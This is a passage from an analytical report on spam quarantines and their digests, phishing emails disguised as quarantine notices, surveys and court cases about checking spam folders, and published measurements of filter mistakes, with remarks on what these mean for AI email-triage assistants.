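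Vanderbilt's announcement gives no reason for the change. One advantage is that signing in identifies the person requesting a message, whereas anyone who has the email can use a link in it. The disadvantage is an extra step to recover each wrongly held message. Microsoft has since reversed the change, and its current digests include a "Release" link if the organization's policy allows it.

Clemson University added a step for recovering the most suspicious quarantined mail. Troutman (2024) announced in *Changes to Clemson email quarantine* that from February 26, 2024, people who wanted to recover a "high confidence" phishing message would have to click "Request Release" and email the help desk to open a ticket. The university wanted its security team to inspect each message first. Troutman reports that the university was receiving more than 2,600 phishing and scam attempts a month. The procedure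 for other quarantined mail stayed the same.

The reason is good, but the procedure is easy to get wrong. The university won't release the message without the ticket, so someone who only clicks "Request Release" won't get it. It would be safer if the click also opened the ticket, as it can in the service that *Quarantine Digest* describes.

Stricter rules also make more work for administrators when the filter is wrong. Check Point's *Override Microsoft’s High Confidence False Positive Phishing* reports customer complaints that many messages Microsoft holds as high-confidence phishing are not phishing, and that administrators spend a lot of time releasing them. Check Point gives no error rate, and it sells a product that automatically releases such messages if its own filter classifies them as clean. The complaint is still plausible, and an organization can test it by counting how many of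 these messages its administrators release.

### Fake digests

People who receive real quarantine digests learn to expect emails that say some of their messages have been held and ask them to click a link before a deadline. Criminals send emails that look just like these digests.

McMaster University's *Phishing Email Scam* reproduces a phishing email that imitated a notice of held mail. In the email, titled "Held Messages", the sender claimed that a "delivery hold" had affected five messages and offered a link to review them. The email also included the university's domain, a notification number and an expiration date. The link led to a fake Microsoft login page that collected passwords.

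Similar emails have appeared repeatedly since. Malwarebytes' *Phishing emails disguised as spam filter alerts are stealing logins* (2025) describes a version that blamed undelivered mail on an upgrade of the "Secure Message system". Help Net Security's *Fake spam filter alerts are hitting inboxes* describes the same trick with a "Move To Inbox" button and a variant that mentioned a "spam quarantine". In February 2026 the security company MailGuard intercepted emails with the subject "18 Messages Held". According to MailGuard's *"Messages Held" phishing emails target Microsoft 365 passwords* (2026), the fake login page showed how many attempts the victim had left before redirecting to the real Office 365 login page, which made the scam less suspicious.

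The latest campaign exploited a real Microsoft 365 outage. In *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures*, Jasmin (2026) reported for Microsoft in November that the emails targeted several industries. iTnews' *Phishers quick to exploit extended M365 outage* describes them as fake service notices that threatened to delete "held" email unless the recipient clicked to restore it. The claim was easy to believe because people were already having trouble with their email.

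One remedy is to let organizations add their own logo, sender name and disclaimer to digests, as Microsoft does. When Microsoft introduced these options, it argued that they train people to recognize legitimate notices. They may help a little, but a criminal who has seen one real digest can copy the logo and wording. The fake pages that Help Net Security describes also relied on trusted logos.

A better remedy is never to require people to click a link in an email. If they open the quarantine from a bookmark or a button inside their mail program, they can ignore the links in every digest, real or fake. The digest is then only a reminder to look. An AI assistant can easily work this way because it usually has its own screen for listing the mail it set aside. If it also emails that list, it should leave out sign-in links.

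### Other ways the system fails

Some security products open the links in incoming email to check whether they are dangerous. If opening a link in a digest is enough to release a message, these products can release it by accident. Microsoft says other companies' products can "randomly select action buttons" in its digests, and that this is one reason messages sometimes leave quarantine unexpectedly.

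The remedy is to ask for confirmation. Trend Micro (2024) announced on August 12 that clicking a link in its digest would open a separate page where the user has to confirm the action, so a scanner that merely opens the link changes nothing. Microsoft announced in *MC744113* (2024) that its quarantine page would show who or what had released each message. This helps an administrator find the cause of an accidental release but doesn't prevent one.

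People can misuse the links as well. Trend Micro warns that anyone who receives a forwarded digest can act on the messages in it, and tells administrators to warn people against forwarding digests. In OPSWAT's system, an administrator can't revoke the rights a digest grants before its link expires, so a short expiry time limits the damage. Requiring people to sign in before releasing a message would also protect against forwarded links.

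A message can be in quarantine without ever appearing in a digest. Microsoft's documentation gives several reasons for this:

- Notices are off by default in some policies that let recipients release mail. Recipients may therefore have the right to release a message that nobody tells them about.
- Microsoft sends no notices for messages that an organization's own mail rules have quarantined.
- If an administrator chooses to leave blocked senders out of the digest, Microsoft also leaves out all quarantined bulk mail.

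The last of these is easy to miss, because the setting's name doesn't suggest that it affects newsletters. If the filter classified the clinic's message as bulk mail, this setting would keep it out of the digest even though the patient had never blocked anyone.

To prevent such gaps, the digest should include the total number of messages in quarantine and a separate count for each category it doesn't list. A line such as "12 other messages, held as bulk mail" would be enough. Administrators should also compare the digest with the quarantine from time to time, since recipients can't notice what it omits.

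Messages can also expire before anyone looks at them. According to Microsoft's instructions for release requests, an unreleased message still disappears on its expiry date. Someone who requests a message on its last day may therefore lose it while waiting for an administrator. The system should pause the expiry as soon as someone requests a message, list expiry dates in the digest, and send a second notice when a message is about to expire. Microsoft's quarantine page also has a filter that helps people returning from leave by showing only the messages that expire today, in the next two days or in the next week.

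The last problem arises when people try to keep the same mistake from repeating. Trend Micro's digest can show "Deliver" and "Deliver & Approve Sender" links side by side, and the second is tempting to anyone tired of rescuing the same sender's mail. If a criminal later takes over that sender's account, the approval may help the criminal's messages get through. Approving a whole domain is riskier still, because if the clinic's booking company sends mail for hundreds of businesses from one domain, the patient would be approving mail from all of them.

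Administrators of OPSWAT's product can let recipients add a sender to the trusted list for the entire organization, so one employee's mistake affects everyone. OPSWAT warns that this makes spammers more likely to end up on the list.

Approvals should therefore be as narrow as possible. Each should cover one sender address and one recipient, and expire after a while unless someone renews it. When administrators release a message, Microsoft lets them approve the sender for a set period. Malware checks should still run on mail from approved senders. The same limits would suit an email agent that learns from corrections, especially if a rule such as "always show me mail from this sender" also makes the agent more willing to act on that sender's requests.

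## How often people check their spam folders

People can recover mail from a spam folder or quarantine digest only if they look at it. Surveys suggest that more than a third of people rarely or never open their spam folders, though none of these surveys is very reliable.

### What people say in surveys

Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports the oldest of three surveys, a poll of visitors to the security publication's own website. MediaPost's *The Email Undertow* summarizes a 2021 survey by Pathwire, which sold email-sending services to businesses. The most recent is ZeroBounce's *Into The Inbox* (2026). ZeroBounce checks address lists for companies that send bulk email and, according to Leslie's *New ZeroBounce Survey*, helps their messages reach the inbox.

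| Survey | Who answered | Look often | Look rarely | Never look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus Bulletin, 2008 | Over 1,000 visitors to its website | 52% "regularly" | 26% "occasionally" | 12% |
| Pathwire, 2021 | 2,000 consumers worldwide | 37.3% once a day | Not given | Not given |
| ZeroBounce, 2026 | 1,091 employed people aged 18 to 65 | Not given | 25% "a few times a year" | 14% |

ZeroBounce's percentages are hard to reconcile. The company also says that 76 percent of people check their spam folders, but adding the 14 percent who never do brings the total to only 90 percent. It asked separately whether people ever look and how often, and it doesn't say whether the 25 percent who check a few times a year are a share of all respondents or only of those who look. If they are a share of those who look, they make up only 19 percent of all respondents. MediaPost's *Boxed Out Of The Inbox*,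 an article about the 2025 edition, says "the remaining 23%" check every month, but 25, 14 and 23 add up to only 62.

Most of the answers in the 2026 edition may also come from earlier years. ZeroBounce first ran the survey in early 2023. The 2025 edition had 985 respondents and the same three percentages, and the company says it "expanded the dataset with fresh responses" for 2026. If it added the new answers to the old ones, about nine in ten answers date from before 2026.

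Pathwire's figures also need some caution. In MediaPost's summary, the shares of people with one, two, three, four, and five or more email addresses add up to 110 percent, so at least one share is wrong.

The surveys also had different respondents and questions. Visitors to a security website probably check their spam folders more than most people. "Regularly" could mean every day or every month. ZeroBounce and Pathwire had a commercial reason to stress how few people look, because marketers who think email in the spam folder goes unread will pay more to keep theirs out of it. Right after giving its figures, ZeroBounce recommends an inbox tester that it sells. On the other hand, people tend to overstate their good habits when asked about them.

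Even so, two of the surveys had similar results. In Virus Bulletin's poll, 38 percent looked only occasionally or never. In ZeroBounce's, between 33 and 39 percent looked a few times a year or never, depending on how one interprets the 25 percent. The similarity may be a coincidence, but these figures are the best estimate available from the surveys. If people overstate how often they look, the true share is higher.

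Virus Bulletin believed that the 12 percent who never check their spam folder trust their filter. Some surely do, but others may not know the folder exists.

Gmail's Promotions tab, which separates marketing mail from the main inbox, is a closer match for AI triage than the spam folder, because much of its mail comes from companies the recipient has dealt with. In Pathwire's survey, 51 percent of people looked at the tab every day, well above the figure for the spam folder. But 25 percent of ZeroBounce's respondents said they never look at it. Evidently, many people ignore mail sorted out of their main inbox even when it isn't labeled as junk.

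None of these figures cover quarantine digests. An organization can count how many messages people release from its digests, but not use that count to tell how many people read the digests. Someone who reads the list and correctly finds nothing to release leaves the same record as someone who deletes the digest unopened. To tell them apart, the organization would also have to record visits to the quarantine page, and even then it would miss people who only read the email.

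### How often is often enough

The table shows how the frequency of checking affects the chance that someone finds a wrongly held message before the system deletes it, for the two common retention periods, and the chance that they find it within three days. The calculation assumes that the person checks the folder at regular intervals, that the message is equally likely to arrive at any time, and that the person always recognizes it.

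| Time between checks | Found if kept for 30 days | Found if kept for 15 days | Found within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One week | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| 30 days | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Three months | 33% | 16% | 3% |

If the service keeps spam for 30 days, a monthly check is enough to recover a receipt or a letter from an old friend. It's nearly useless for a clinic's message about an appointment three days away. Even someone who checks every week will find such a message too late more often than not.

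People who check their spam folders a few times a year, as up to a quarter of ZeroBounce's respondents said they do, lose most of their wrongly held mail for good. By the earlier comparison of harms, a filter should be about 99.85 percent sure that a message is spam before holding it if the user finds only a third of wrongly held messages, compared with 90 percent if the user finds them all.

The right threshold therefore depends on how often the user checks the ignored mail. An AI assistant that lists this mail on its own screen can record when the user last opened that screen. If the user hasn't looked for a month, the assistant should set aside less mail or move the doubtful messages to somewhere the user does look.

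### What makes people look

People open the spam folder for two reasons. Some check it routinely in case it contains something they want. Others look for a particular message that hasn't arrived, such as a password reset code. Looking for a particular message is easier, because the person knows what to look for and can stop once they find it, but only routine checking turns up mail they weren't expecting.

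Surveys tend not to separate regular checking from an occasional search for a missing message. ZeroBounce asked, "Do you ever check your spam folder?", and someone who looked once last year for a missing receipt could truthfully say yes. Virus Bulletin's figures are a little more useful here because they are about checking for the filter's mistakes. ZeroBounce guesses that people look out of "fear of missing out" or because they have found real mail there before.

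Even people who are expecting a message don't always think to check their spam folder. In a case before Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 2019), a man phoned an estate agent about a house on August 18, 2016. The agent emailed him the details that day, but the message went to his spam folder. Eleven days later he phoned again and asked the agent to resend it. The second message, sent on August 30, also went to spam, and he found it only on September 2, when the agent mentioned the emails while showing him and his wife the house.

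A deadline gives people a date to start looking for a message, but it helps little if nobody knows when the message will come. In the Florida case about the law firm that deleted its suspected spam, the hearing on legal fees took place in January 2013, and the judge didn't issue the order until March 2014. Few people would stay alert for 14 months. The opposing firm didn't have to, because its paralegal checked the docket regularly.

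A sender can also prompt the recipient to check their spam folder, as the Austrian agent did. The recipient can then find a message they knew nothing about, but only if the sender notices the lack of a reply and has another way to reach them. The clinic that moved an appointment will probably take silence as agreement.

A digest works even when nobody knows a message is missing, because it shows the list to people who would never have opened the folder. That makes it the best of these prompts for unexpected mail, provided people read it.

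### What courts expect

Courts have shown little sympathy for people who miss a message because they didn't look in the right folder. The strictest example is a ruling by the regional court in Bonn, Germany (Landgericht Bonn), which the insurance seller exali describes in *Wenn der Spamordner 90.000 Euro kostet… und der Anwalt dafür haftet* ("When the spam folder costs 90,000 euros… and the lawyer is liable"). A lawyer had persuaded the other side to settle for about €196,000, but he missed the offer in his spam folder. It didn't reach his client in time, and the client had to pay almost €286,000. The court held the lawyer liable for the difference and said that a lawyer must check the spam folder every day.

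*Emails in spam folders are considered delivered*, an article by NoSpamProxy, which sells email filters, dates the judgment to January 10, 2014. In its more cautious wording, failing to check the folder daily "may" be a culpable breach of duty. Both companies profit from worry about missed email, but their accounts agree on the main point.

That ruling was about what a lawyer owes a client, but the Austrian case involved an ordinary couple buying a home. After they bought the house, the agency sued them for a commission of €7,560. On September 16, they had tried to cancel their contract with the agency, which the law allowed them to do within 14 days. The first court counted from September 2, when they viewed the house, so the cancellation was just in time. The appeal court counted from August 30, when the second email reached the spam folder, so the cancellation was too late.

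The OGH let the appeal court's decision stand. Under Austrian law, an electronic message counts as received once the recipient can retrieve it "under ordinary circumstances", whether or not they read it. The man had given the agent his email address, and the couple never claimed they couldn't open the messages. The messages therefore counted as received during the three days they were in the spam folder, which decided the case.

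Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2023), took the same view of official documents that authorities send to a person's electronic address without requiring proof of delivery. It cited its 2022 decision to refuse a second chance to someone who had not checked their spam folder and missed a document.

American courts have mostly faced the question when a lawyer misses a notice and asks for a case to be reopened. A federal appeals court decided one such case in *Kevin Rollins versus Home Depot USA, Incorporated* (Ho, 2021). Rollins had injured himself moving a bathtub for Home Depot, his employer, and sued the company. On May 7, 2020, Home Depot asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Rollins's lawyer had 14 days to respond, but his email system had put the notice in a folder called "other", though all the earlier notices had gone to his main inbox. He didn't respond,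 and the judge ruled for Home Depot on May 27.

The appeals court didn't doubt the lawyer's good faith but refused to help. It said he was "in the best position" to make sure his own email worked, and that he could have checked the docket once the deadline for such requests had passed. Ho cited the same court's 2019 decision to refuse relief to lawyers whose faulty antivirus software had sent court emails to a spam folder.

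The Rollins case is the closest of these to AI triage, because the email system had apparently sorted the notice as less important mail rather than spam. Microsoft Outlook, for example, can divide an inbox into "Focused" and "Other", though the opinion doesn't name the program the lawyer used.

In the American rulings, the courts don't specify how often a lawyer must open each folder. They put more weight on checking the docket, which is sensible because a docket shows what the court has done even if the lawyer sees none of the emails about it. People can check other important matters the same way, for example on a bank's website or a clinic's booking page. An AI assistant with access to those sites could do it for them.

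In the Austrian, Florida and Home Depot cases, the recipients learned of the missing message from someone on the other side. The estate agent mentioned the emails at the viewing. In Florida, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal, the opposing firm's paralegal got in touch when the utility had not paid the legal fees within the 30 days the court had allowed. Rollins's lawyer heard about the judgment on June 3, when he contacted Home Depot's lawyers to discuss a settlement. He had also spoken to them a few days after they filed their request, but didn't learn of it then. These cases show that the recipient may be the last to know about a missing message, but they don't show how common the problem is, because lawsuits involve people who failed to look.

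None of these cases involved an AI assistant, but much of their reasoning would apply to one. A message that an assistant has archived or left off a task list is at least as easy to retrieve as one in a spam folder, so an Austrian court would probably treat it as received. Quarantined mail that only an administrator can open is a harder case, because the recipient can't retrieve it alone.

### A user who stopped checking

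Ho quoted an earlier decision in which judges compared a lawyer's complaint about electronic filing to the excuse "my dog ate my homework". In November, Siegler (2026) joked in *Blame My AI Agent* that the new excuse is that the AI agent didn't flag the message.

M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, used to clear his inbox every day by "snoozing" messages, which hides them until later. He thinks he was probably spending more time managing email than answering it. Three AI assistants, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, now each send him a morning summary that includes the key messages in his inbox. He also had Muse build a page that lists the messages he needs to answer, with any deadlines, and the replies he is waiting for.

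At first he didn't trust the assistants and kept checking the inbox himself. After a few months he became comfortable leaving it to them, largely because he found them very good at picking out the important messages.

This is one person's report, and Siegler gives no count of the messages the assistants missed. He bases his confidence mainly on the messages they showed him, and he can't tell from those what they left out. The months when he still read the inbox were a real test, because he could have noticed an important message missing from a summary. But he has since stopped, so a change to the software or to the kind of mail he receives could make the assistants worse without his noticing.

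Siegler is much more careful about outgoing mail than incoming mail. He rejects every reply the assistants draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name and finds reviewing the drafts tedious. Yet a bad draft is easier to catch than a mistake with incoming mail, since he can read the draft before sending it.

Using three assistants at once gives him some protection for now. If one leaves out an important message, another may include it, and he could easily find such gaps by comparing their lists, though he doesn't mention doing so. He is testing the assistants to see which one he trusts most, and if he keeps only that one, he'll no longer be able to compare them.

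## What checking finds and what it misses

Mail services can easily count how often people rescue messages from a spam folder or quarantine. That count is an incomplete measure of the filter's mistakes because it leaves out every wanted message that the recipient never saw or didn't recognize.

### Why rescues undercount mistakes

To recover a wrongly held message, a recipient has to notice it before the system deletes it and realize that they want it. On average, then:

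wanted mail recovered = wanted mail held × chance of seeing it × chance of recognizing it

In the invented mailbox from earlier, the filter wrongly holds 10 of 1,000 wanted messages in a month. If the recipient sees 60 percent of those 10 and recognizes 80 percent of the ones they see, they recover 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8 messages. An administrator who treats the recovered messages as a full list of mistakes will estimate the false-positive rate at about 0.5 percent, when it is 1 percent.

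Dividing the number of rescues by the two chances gives an estimate of the filter's mistakes. The table shows how many wanted messages the filter must hold, on average, for the recipient to rescue five.

| Chance of seeing | Chance of recognizing | Wanted messages held |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 60% | 80% | 10 |
| 33% | 80% | 19 |
| 10% | 50% | 100 |

A fall in rescues is hard to interpret for the same reason. The filter may have improved, or the company may have switched from daily to weekly digests, so people see less of the mail the filter holds. The maker of an email agent has the same problem when counting how often users undo the agent's decisions.

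Rescued messages are also a poor sample of the mistakes. Suppose the recipient was expecting five of the 10 wrongly held messages, and rescued four of those but only one of the other five. Anyone who studies only the rescues will conclude that the messages the filter wrongly holds are mostly expected ones, though it wrongly held five of each kind.

The formula covers only mail that the system holds. MarketingProfs summarizes a study of nearly a trillion marketing messages sent in the first half of 2013 to people who had agreed to receive them. About 4 percent went to spam folders, and another 18 percent were blocked or went missing. Checking every spam folder would therefore have found fewer than one in five of the messages that failed to reach the inbox.

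Finally, people sometimes rescue junk. Those rescues have to come off the total before it can serve as a minimum for the filter's mistakes.

### What two quarantine logs recorded

Jelena Isacenkova and Davide Balzarotti, of the French research school Eurecom, twice studied the logs of a commercial quarantine that companies used. The first study is Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011), in *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment*, and the second, from 2014, is Isacenkova and Balzarotti, in *Shades of Gray*. The product was a challenge-response filter, which asks unknown senders to prove that they are human:

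1. If the sender is on the recipient's whitelist, a list of approved senders, the system delivers the message. If the sender is on the recipient's blacklist, it discards the message.
2. The system runs everyone else's mail through a virus scanner and checks on the sending server, and discards what fails.
3. It quarantines the rest and emails each sender a link to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.
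4. If the sender solves the puzzle, the system delivers the message and adds the sender to the whitelist.
5. Otherwise, the message stays in quarantine for 30 days. The recipient gets a daily digest and can approve the sender from there.

The totals from the two studies are below. The percentages are shares of the quarantined messages.

| | July to December 2010 | August 2011 to January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
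| Organizations | 47 companies | 13 mail servers |
| Users | 19,426 | 10,025 |
| Incoming messages | 90,368,573 | 11,203,905 |
| Quarantined messages | 4,299,610 | 3,331,349 |
| Messages that recipients opened | Not given | 104,273 (3.1%) |
| Messages that recipients whitelisted | 55,850 (1.3%) | 42,384 (1.3%) |
| Challenges that senders solved | 150,809 (3.5%) | 166,279 (5.0%) |

Recipients whitelisted the same share of the quarantine in both periods. In the first period, senders recovered 2.7 times as many messages as recipients did, and in the second, 3.9 times as many.

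Senders also recovered messages faster than recipients did. In the 2010 data, half of the recovered messages reached the inbox within 30 minutes, mostly because the sender had solved the puzzle. Senders who hadn't solved it after four hours were unlikely ever to do so. Recipients who used the digest typically recovered a message between four hours and three days after it arrived.

This suits a person writing to a stranger, because the sender is still at the keyboard when the challenge arrives. It doesn't help with the clinic's message, because the booking software can't solve a puzzle. The patient would still have to find the message in the digest.

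Delays like this were rare. About 94 percent of the messages that reached inboxes came from whitelisted senders and arrived at once, and only 0.6 percent arrived more than a day late. But the late messages probably came mostly from new contacts and automated systems, and people are least likely to notice when such mail is missing.

Challenging senders also produces backscatter, because spammers forge their return addresses. Only 49 percent of the 4.3 million challenges in the first study reached a mail server that accepted them, and nobody opened the link in 94 percent of those. Many of the undelivered challenges went to addresses that didn't exist. A few people solved challenges for messages they hadn't sent, and Isacenkova and Balzarotti estimate that this let through one spam message for every 10,000 challenges.

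### Five or six messages a day

In the second study, Isacenkova and Balzarotti state that users manually check five to six quarantined messages a day on average, and read and whitelist 1.5. Isacenkova's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Bulk Email Campaigns using a Challenge-Response Anti-Spam System*, is based on the same data and gives the same averages.

These can't be averages over all users. The system quarantined only 1.8 messages per user per day (3,331,349 messages across 10,025 users and 184 days), so the average user didn't have five to check. According to the log, users opened about 10 messages each in six months, or one every two and a half weeks.

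The most likely explanation is that the averages cover only the days on which a user did something in the quarantine. At 5.5 messages a day, 104,273 opened messages would account for about 19,000 such days, or about two days in six months for each of the 10,025 users.

Isacenkova and Balzarotti report that users opened 3,888 spam messages, that one user in five opened at least one, and that those who did opened about five each. That means about 780 people opened spam, and if they are one in five, there were about 3,900 users in total. These figures also suggest that "users" here may mean only those who opened any quarantined mail, and that more than 6,000 of the 10,025 may have opened none.

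That doesn't prove they never looked. Some may have read only the digest, since the researchers cite a figure of 70 percent for people who judge mail by the sender and subject line alone. Users opened 3.1 percent of the messages, so the chance that they saw any given one is at least that high. It could be several times higher, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

### When people rescue the wrong mail

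To see what people were opening and approving, Isacenkova and Balzarotti grouped about half of the quarantined messages into 12,250 campaigns, each made up of at least 30 messages with nearly identical subject lines. They labeled 2,000 campaigns by hand and trained software to classify the rest. They counted a campaign as spam only if it looked malicious, fraudulent or illegal, and treated lawful marketing as legitimate even if nobody had asked for it. By this standard, 80 percent of the campaigns were legitimate, 17 percent were spam and about 3 percent were undecided.

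Users opened messages from 25 percent of the spam campaigns and whitelisted messages from 6 percent. The table gives the average numbers for campaigns in which users took that action at least once. (A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals use to send spam.)

| Type of campaign | Messages opened | Messages whitelisted |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters and notifications | 6 | 4 |
| Commercial marketing | 3.6 | 2.9 |
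| Scams and phishing | 2.9 | 2.25 |
| Spam from botnets | 7.3 | 1.26 |

People opened a lot of botnet spam, much of it for drugs and pirated software, but approved little of it. Some may have wanted the products, but most seem to have recognized the messages as junk after reading them. Scams were more dangerous, because users approved almost as many messages per scam campaign as per ordinary marketing campaign. But the researchers had only 150 scam campaigns and identified them without seeing the text of any message.

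The botnet figure also overstates people's interest in spam, because spam campaigns were about twice as large as legitimate ones. By a rough calculation from the study's totals, users opened 0.8 percent of the spam and 1.6 percent of the legitimate bulk mail.

Isacenkova and Balzarotti report a 0.0005 percent probability that a user whitelists a spam message, compared with 0.36 percent for a legitimate one. The first number must be an error. It would mean two or three approvals among about 485,000 spam messages, but users approved at least one message in 6 percent of roughly 2,200 spam campaigns, or at least 130 messages. The correct figure is probably about 0.03 percent.

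Spam made up only about 3 percent of the bulk messages that users whitelisted, so subtracting it barely lowers the minimum estimate of the filter's mistakes. But one approved scam can do more harm than a hundred rescued newsletters do good, and approval also lets in the scammer's next message. About one quarantined message in 740 had a malicious attachment. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone opened those attachments or followed links.

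The puzzle also didn't keep scammers out. In scam campaigns where senders solved at least one puzzle, they solved 7.6 on average, mostly from West African internet addresses. They could pass a test for being human because real people run these scams.

The researchers suggest putting lawful bulk mail in its own folder, so that people looking for a missing newsletter don't have to search through scams. An AI assistant's list of ignored mail should likewise keep anything suspicious separate from receipts and newsletters.

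Only about 5,000 of the 42,384 whitelisted messages belonged to bulk campaigns. The rest, nearly nine in ten, came from the half of the quarantine that the researchers couldn't group into campaigns. Almost 40 percent of that half came from webmail providers such as Gmail, which suggests it included a lot of personal mail. People seem to use a quarantine mainly to find messages written to them individually.

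### People who accept a wrong label

A person may also see a wrongly held message and leave it where it is. _Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!_ (Sharevski, Vander Loop and Ferguson, 2024) describes a study in which 40 university students sorted through their own Gmail spam folders while wearing virtual-reality headsets. The day before, the researchers had secretly sent each student a harmless message that they expected Gmail to treat as suspicious. Half the students were to get a genuine email about opening an Amazon Web Services account, and half a supposed invoice with a blank document attached.

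Gmail showed its ordinary gray spam banner to 24 of the students. Of these, 17 were satisfied that the planted message belonged in the spam folder, four looked at it briefly, two said they would unsubscribe, and one said they would delete everything.

This is weak evidence that people overlook mail they want. The students hadn't opened an Amazon account or ordered anything, so they had good reason to leave both messages alone. The researchers call the messages false positives because they were harmless, not because the students wanted them. A better test would be to plant a message the students were waiting for, such as a reply from a teacher.

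The study suggests that a label affects what people do. About 75 percent of the students who saw any warning said they wouldn't interact with the message, compared with 2 of the 10 who saw none. But the warnings came from Gmail, not the researchers, and the flagged messages may simply have looked worse. The students also knew they were looking in a spam folder.

Half of the students said they had to search their spam folders for important mail, including login codes, newsletters and messages from possible employers. Students also complained about the banner, which offered a button to report the message as "not spam" but gave so little information that one student said "you don't know what to do with that". Of the 24 who saw it, 21 relied on the context of the message instead. A specific reason, such as "you have never written to this sender", would give students something to check against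 what they know.

### How much of the spam folder people rescue

The largest published counts of rescues from ordinary spam folders come from Return Path, a company that helped marketers get their email delivered. It monitored the mailboxes of a volunteer panel and counted how often members clicked "This is not spam". The company announced that panel members rescued 0.17 percent of more than a billion messages in the first quarter of 2013.

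Reports disagree about what those billion messages were. MediaPost's *Marketers With High Email TINS Rates Engage Users* describes them as messages sent to spam folders, while MarketingProfs describes them as messages the panel received, which would include those in the inbox. The difference matters a great deal because only a small part of the mail goes to spam.

A fuller version of the announcement, published by Digital Strategy Consulting, suggests that the rescue rate is a share of all mail. According to its description of the method, Return Path counted messages in the inbox, the spam folder and the trash, as well as messages that people had moved. The announcement also presents it as surprising that senders whose mail went to spam most often had the lowest rescue rates. That is surprising only if the rate is a share of all mail, since those senders had more messages to rescue.

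If 4 percent of the mail was in spam folders, as in the study of opt-in marketing from the same year, then 0.17 percent of all mail is about 4 percent of the mail in those folders. This is only an estimate, because the two figures come from different samples.

Return Path later changed the definition. *The 2019 Hidden Metrics of Email Deliverability* (2019) defines the rescue rate as a share of the messages delivered to the spam folder. The table gives the rates under both definitions, using the share of mail that Return Path found in spam folders each year (14 percent in 2017 and 9 percent in 2018).

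| Year | Rescued, as a share of spam-folder mail | Rescued, as a share of all mail |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 4% (calculated) | 0.17% |
| 2017 | 1.77% | About 0.25% (calculated) |
| 2018 | 0.02% | About 0.002% (calculated) |

The 2018 rate isn't credible. It was 0.02 percent in every quarter, so nearly all of the 99 percent drop happened at the turn of the year. A change in how Return Path collected or counted the clicks explains this much better than the company's suggestion that rescues fell because less mail went to spam. A smaller spam folder doesn't by itself lower the share of it that people rescue.

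Excluding 2018, the rescue rates in the logs are fairly similar. People rescued 1.3 percent of the mail in the Eurecom quarantines and about 2 to 4 percent of the commercial mail in Return Path's spam folders. These figures are minimums for the share of held mail that recipients wanted, not false-positive rates.

Rescue rates varied widely by type of sender. In 2013, panel members rescued 0.59 percent of messages from banks and insurers, compared with 0.11 percent from retailers and 0.10 percent from social networks. According to the announcement, this is because financial messages often concern the recipient's own account. In 2018, shipping and telephone companies had the highest rates, which fits the same pattern despite the problems with that year's overall rate.

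### Gray mail

All these rates are based on the assumption that each message is either wanted or unwanted. In *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann studied gray mail, their term for messages that different recipients could reasonably put in different categories, such as a shop's monthly advertisement to past customers.

The data came from Hotmail, where Microsoft asked more than 200,000 volunteers a day to label one of their own messages as good or spam. The system chose each message at random, whether it was headed for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion. Random selection avoids the main weakness of counting rescues, because the volunteers judged filtered messages they might never have found themselves. The sample still left out mail that Microsoft deleted immediately, such as mail from known spammers.

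Chang and colleagues searched 2,672,222 labeled messages from April and May 2007 for campaigns of at least five nearly identical messages. They found 41,068 campaigns, containing 848,153 messages. Of these messages, 28.6 percent belonged to campaigns that recipients unanimously considered spam, and 4.6 percent belonged to campaigns they unanimously considered good. The other 66.8 percent belonged to campaigns on which recipients disagreed.

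Some of the disagreements must have been careless clicks. Counting a campaign as gray only if 20 to 80 percent of its recipients called it spam lowers the share to 25.4 percent of campaign messages. Gray mail therefore made up between 8.1 and 21.2 percent of all labeled mail, and perhaps more, because the method missed small campaigns.

A filter that treats all recipients alike has to get some of this mail wrong. If 3 of 20 recipients call a newsletter spam, the best it can do is deliver all 20 copies and make three mistakes. Chang and colleagues applied this majority rule to every campaign and calculated that even a perfect filter of this kind would make 23,749 false positives and 17,319 false negatives, an error rate of 1.54 percent.

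That figure is too low. The two numbers add up to 41,068, exactly the number of campaigns, so the researchers may have counted campaigns instead of messages. By the stricter definition, about 215,000 messages were gray, and at least a fifth of the recipients in each gray campaign disagreed with the majority. That makes about 43,000 mistakes, or 1.6 percent of all the mail, before counting the less divided campaigns.

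The researchers also checked how much the choice of labels affects a filter's test results. Replacing each recipient's label with the majority's in the training data hardly improved the filter, but doing the same in the test data raised its score sharply, though its decisions were the same. A test with one "correct" label per message will make a filter look better than it seems to its users.

Their remedy was to adjust the filter for each user. It combines the odds that a message is spam, judging by its contents, with the odds for that user's mail in general:

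combined odds = odds from contents × user's odds ÷ average odds

Suppose the filter holds a message when the combined odds of spam reach 9 to 1, or 90 percent. In the Hotmail sample, 58.1 percent of messages were spam, so the average odds were about 1.39 to 1. For a user who labels 80 percent of their mail as spam (odds of 4 to 1), the filter holds a message once the spam probability estimated from its contents reaches about 76 percent, compared with about 97 percent for a user who labels 30 percent as spam.

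With this adjustment, the filter caught up to 40 percent more of the spam in gray mail while keeping false positives low. But the adjustment is a crude measure of taste. A person may label a lot of mail as spam because they dislike newsletters, or because spammers have their address. It also doesn't show which newsletters someone likes. An AI assistant could do better by using what its user reads and answers.

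### What published error rates measure

Companies and researchers publish much lower error rates than the gray-mail study would suggest. They count different things, as the table shows.

| System | Error rate | How the mistakes were counted |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger Technologies' filter | Under 0.0001% of blocked messages | Complaints to the company |
| Gmail, 2015 | Under 0.05% of wanted mail | Google's own statement, with no method given |
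| Isacenkova and Balzarotti's campaign classifier | 0.2% of legitimate campaigns | Researchers' labels for 2,000 campaigns |
| An earlier challenge-response system | About 1% | A controlled experiment |
| Best possible single filter for Hotmail, 2007 | At least 1.6% of all mail, counting both kinds of error | Recipients' own labels |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the systems, years and denominators differ. But the lowest comes from waiting for complaints, and the highest comes from asking recipients about randomly chosen messages.

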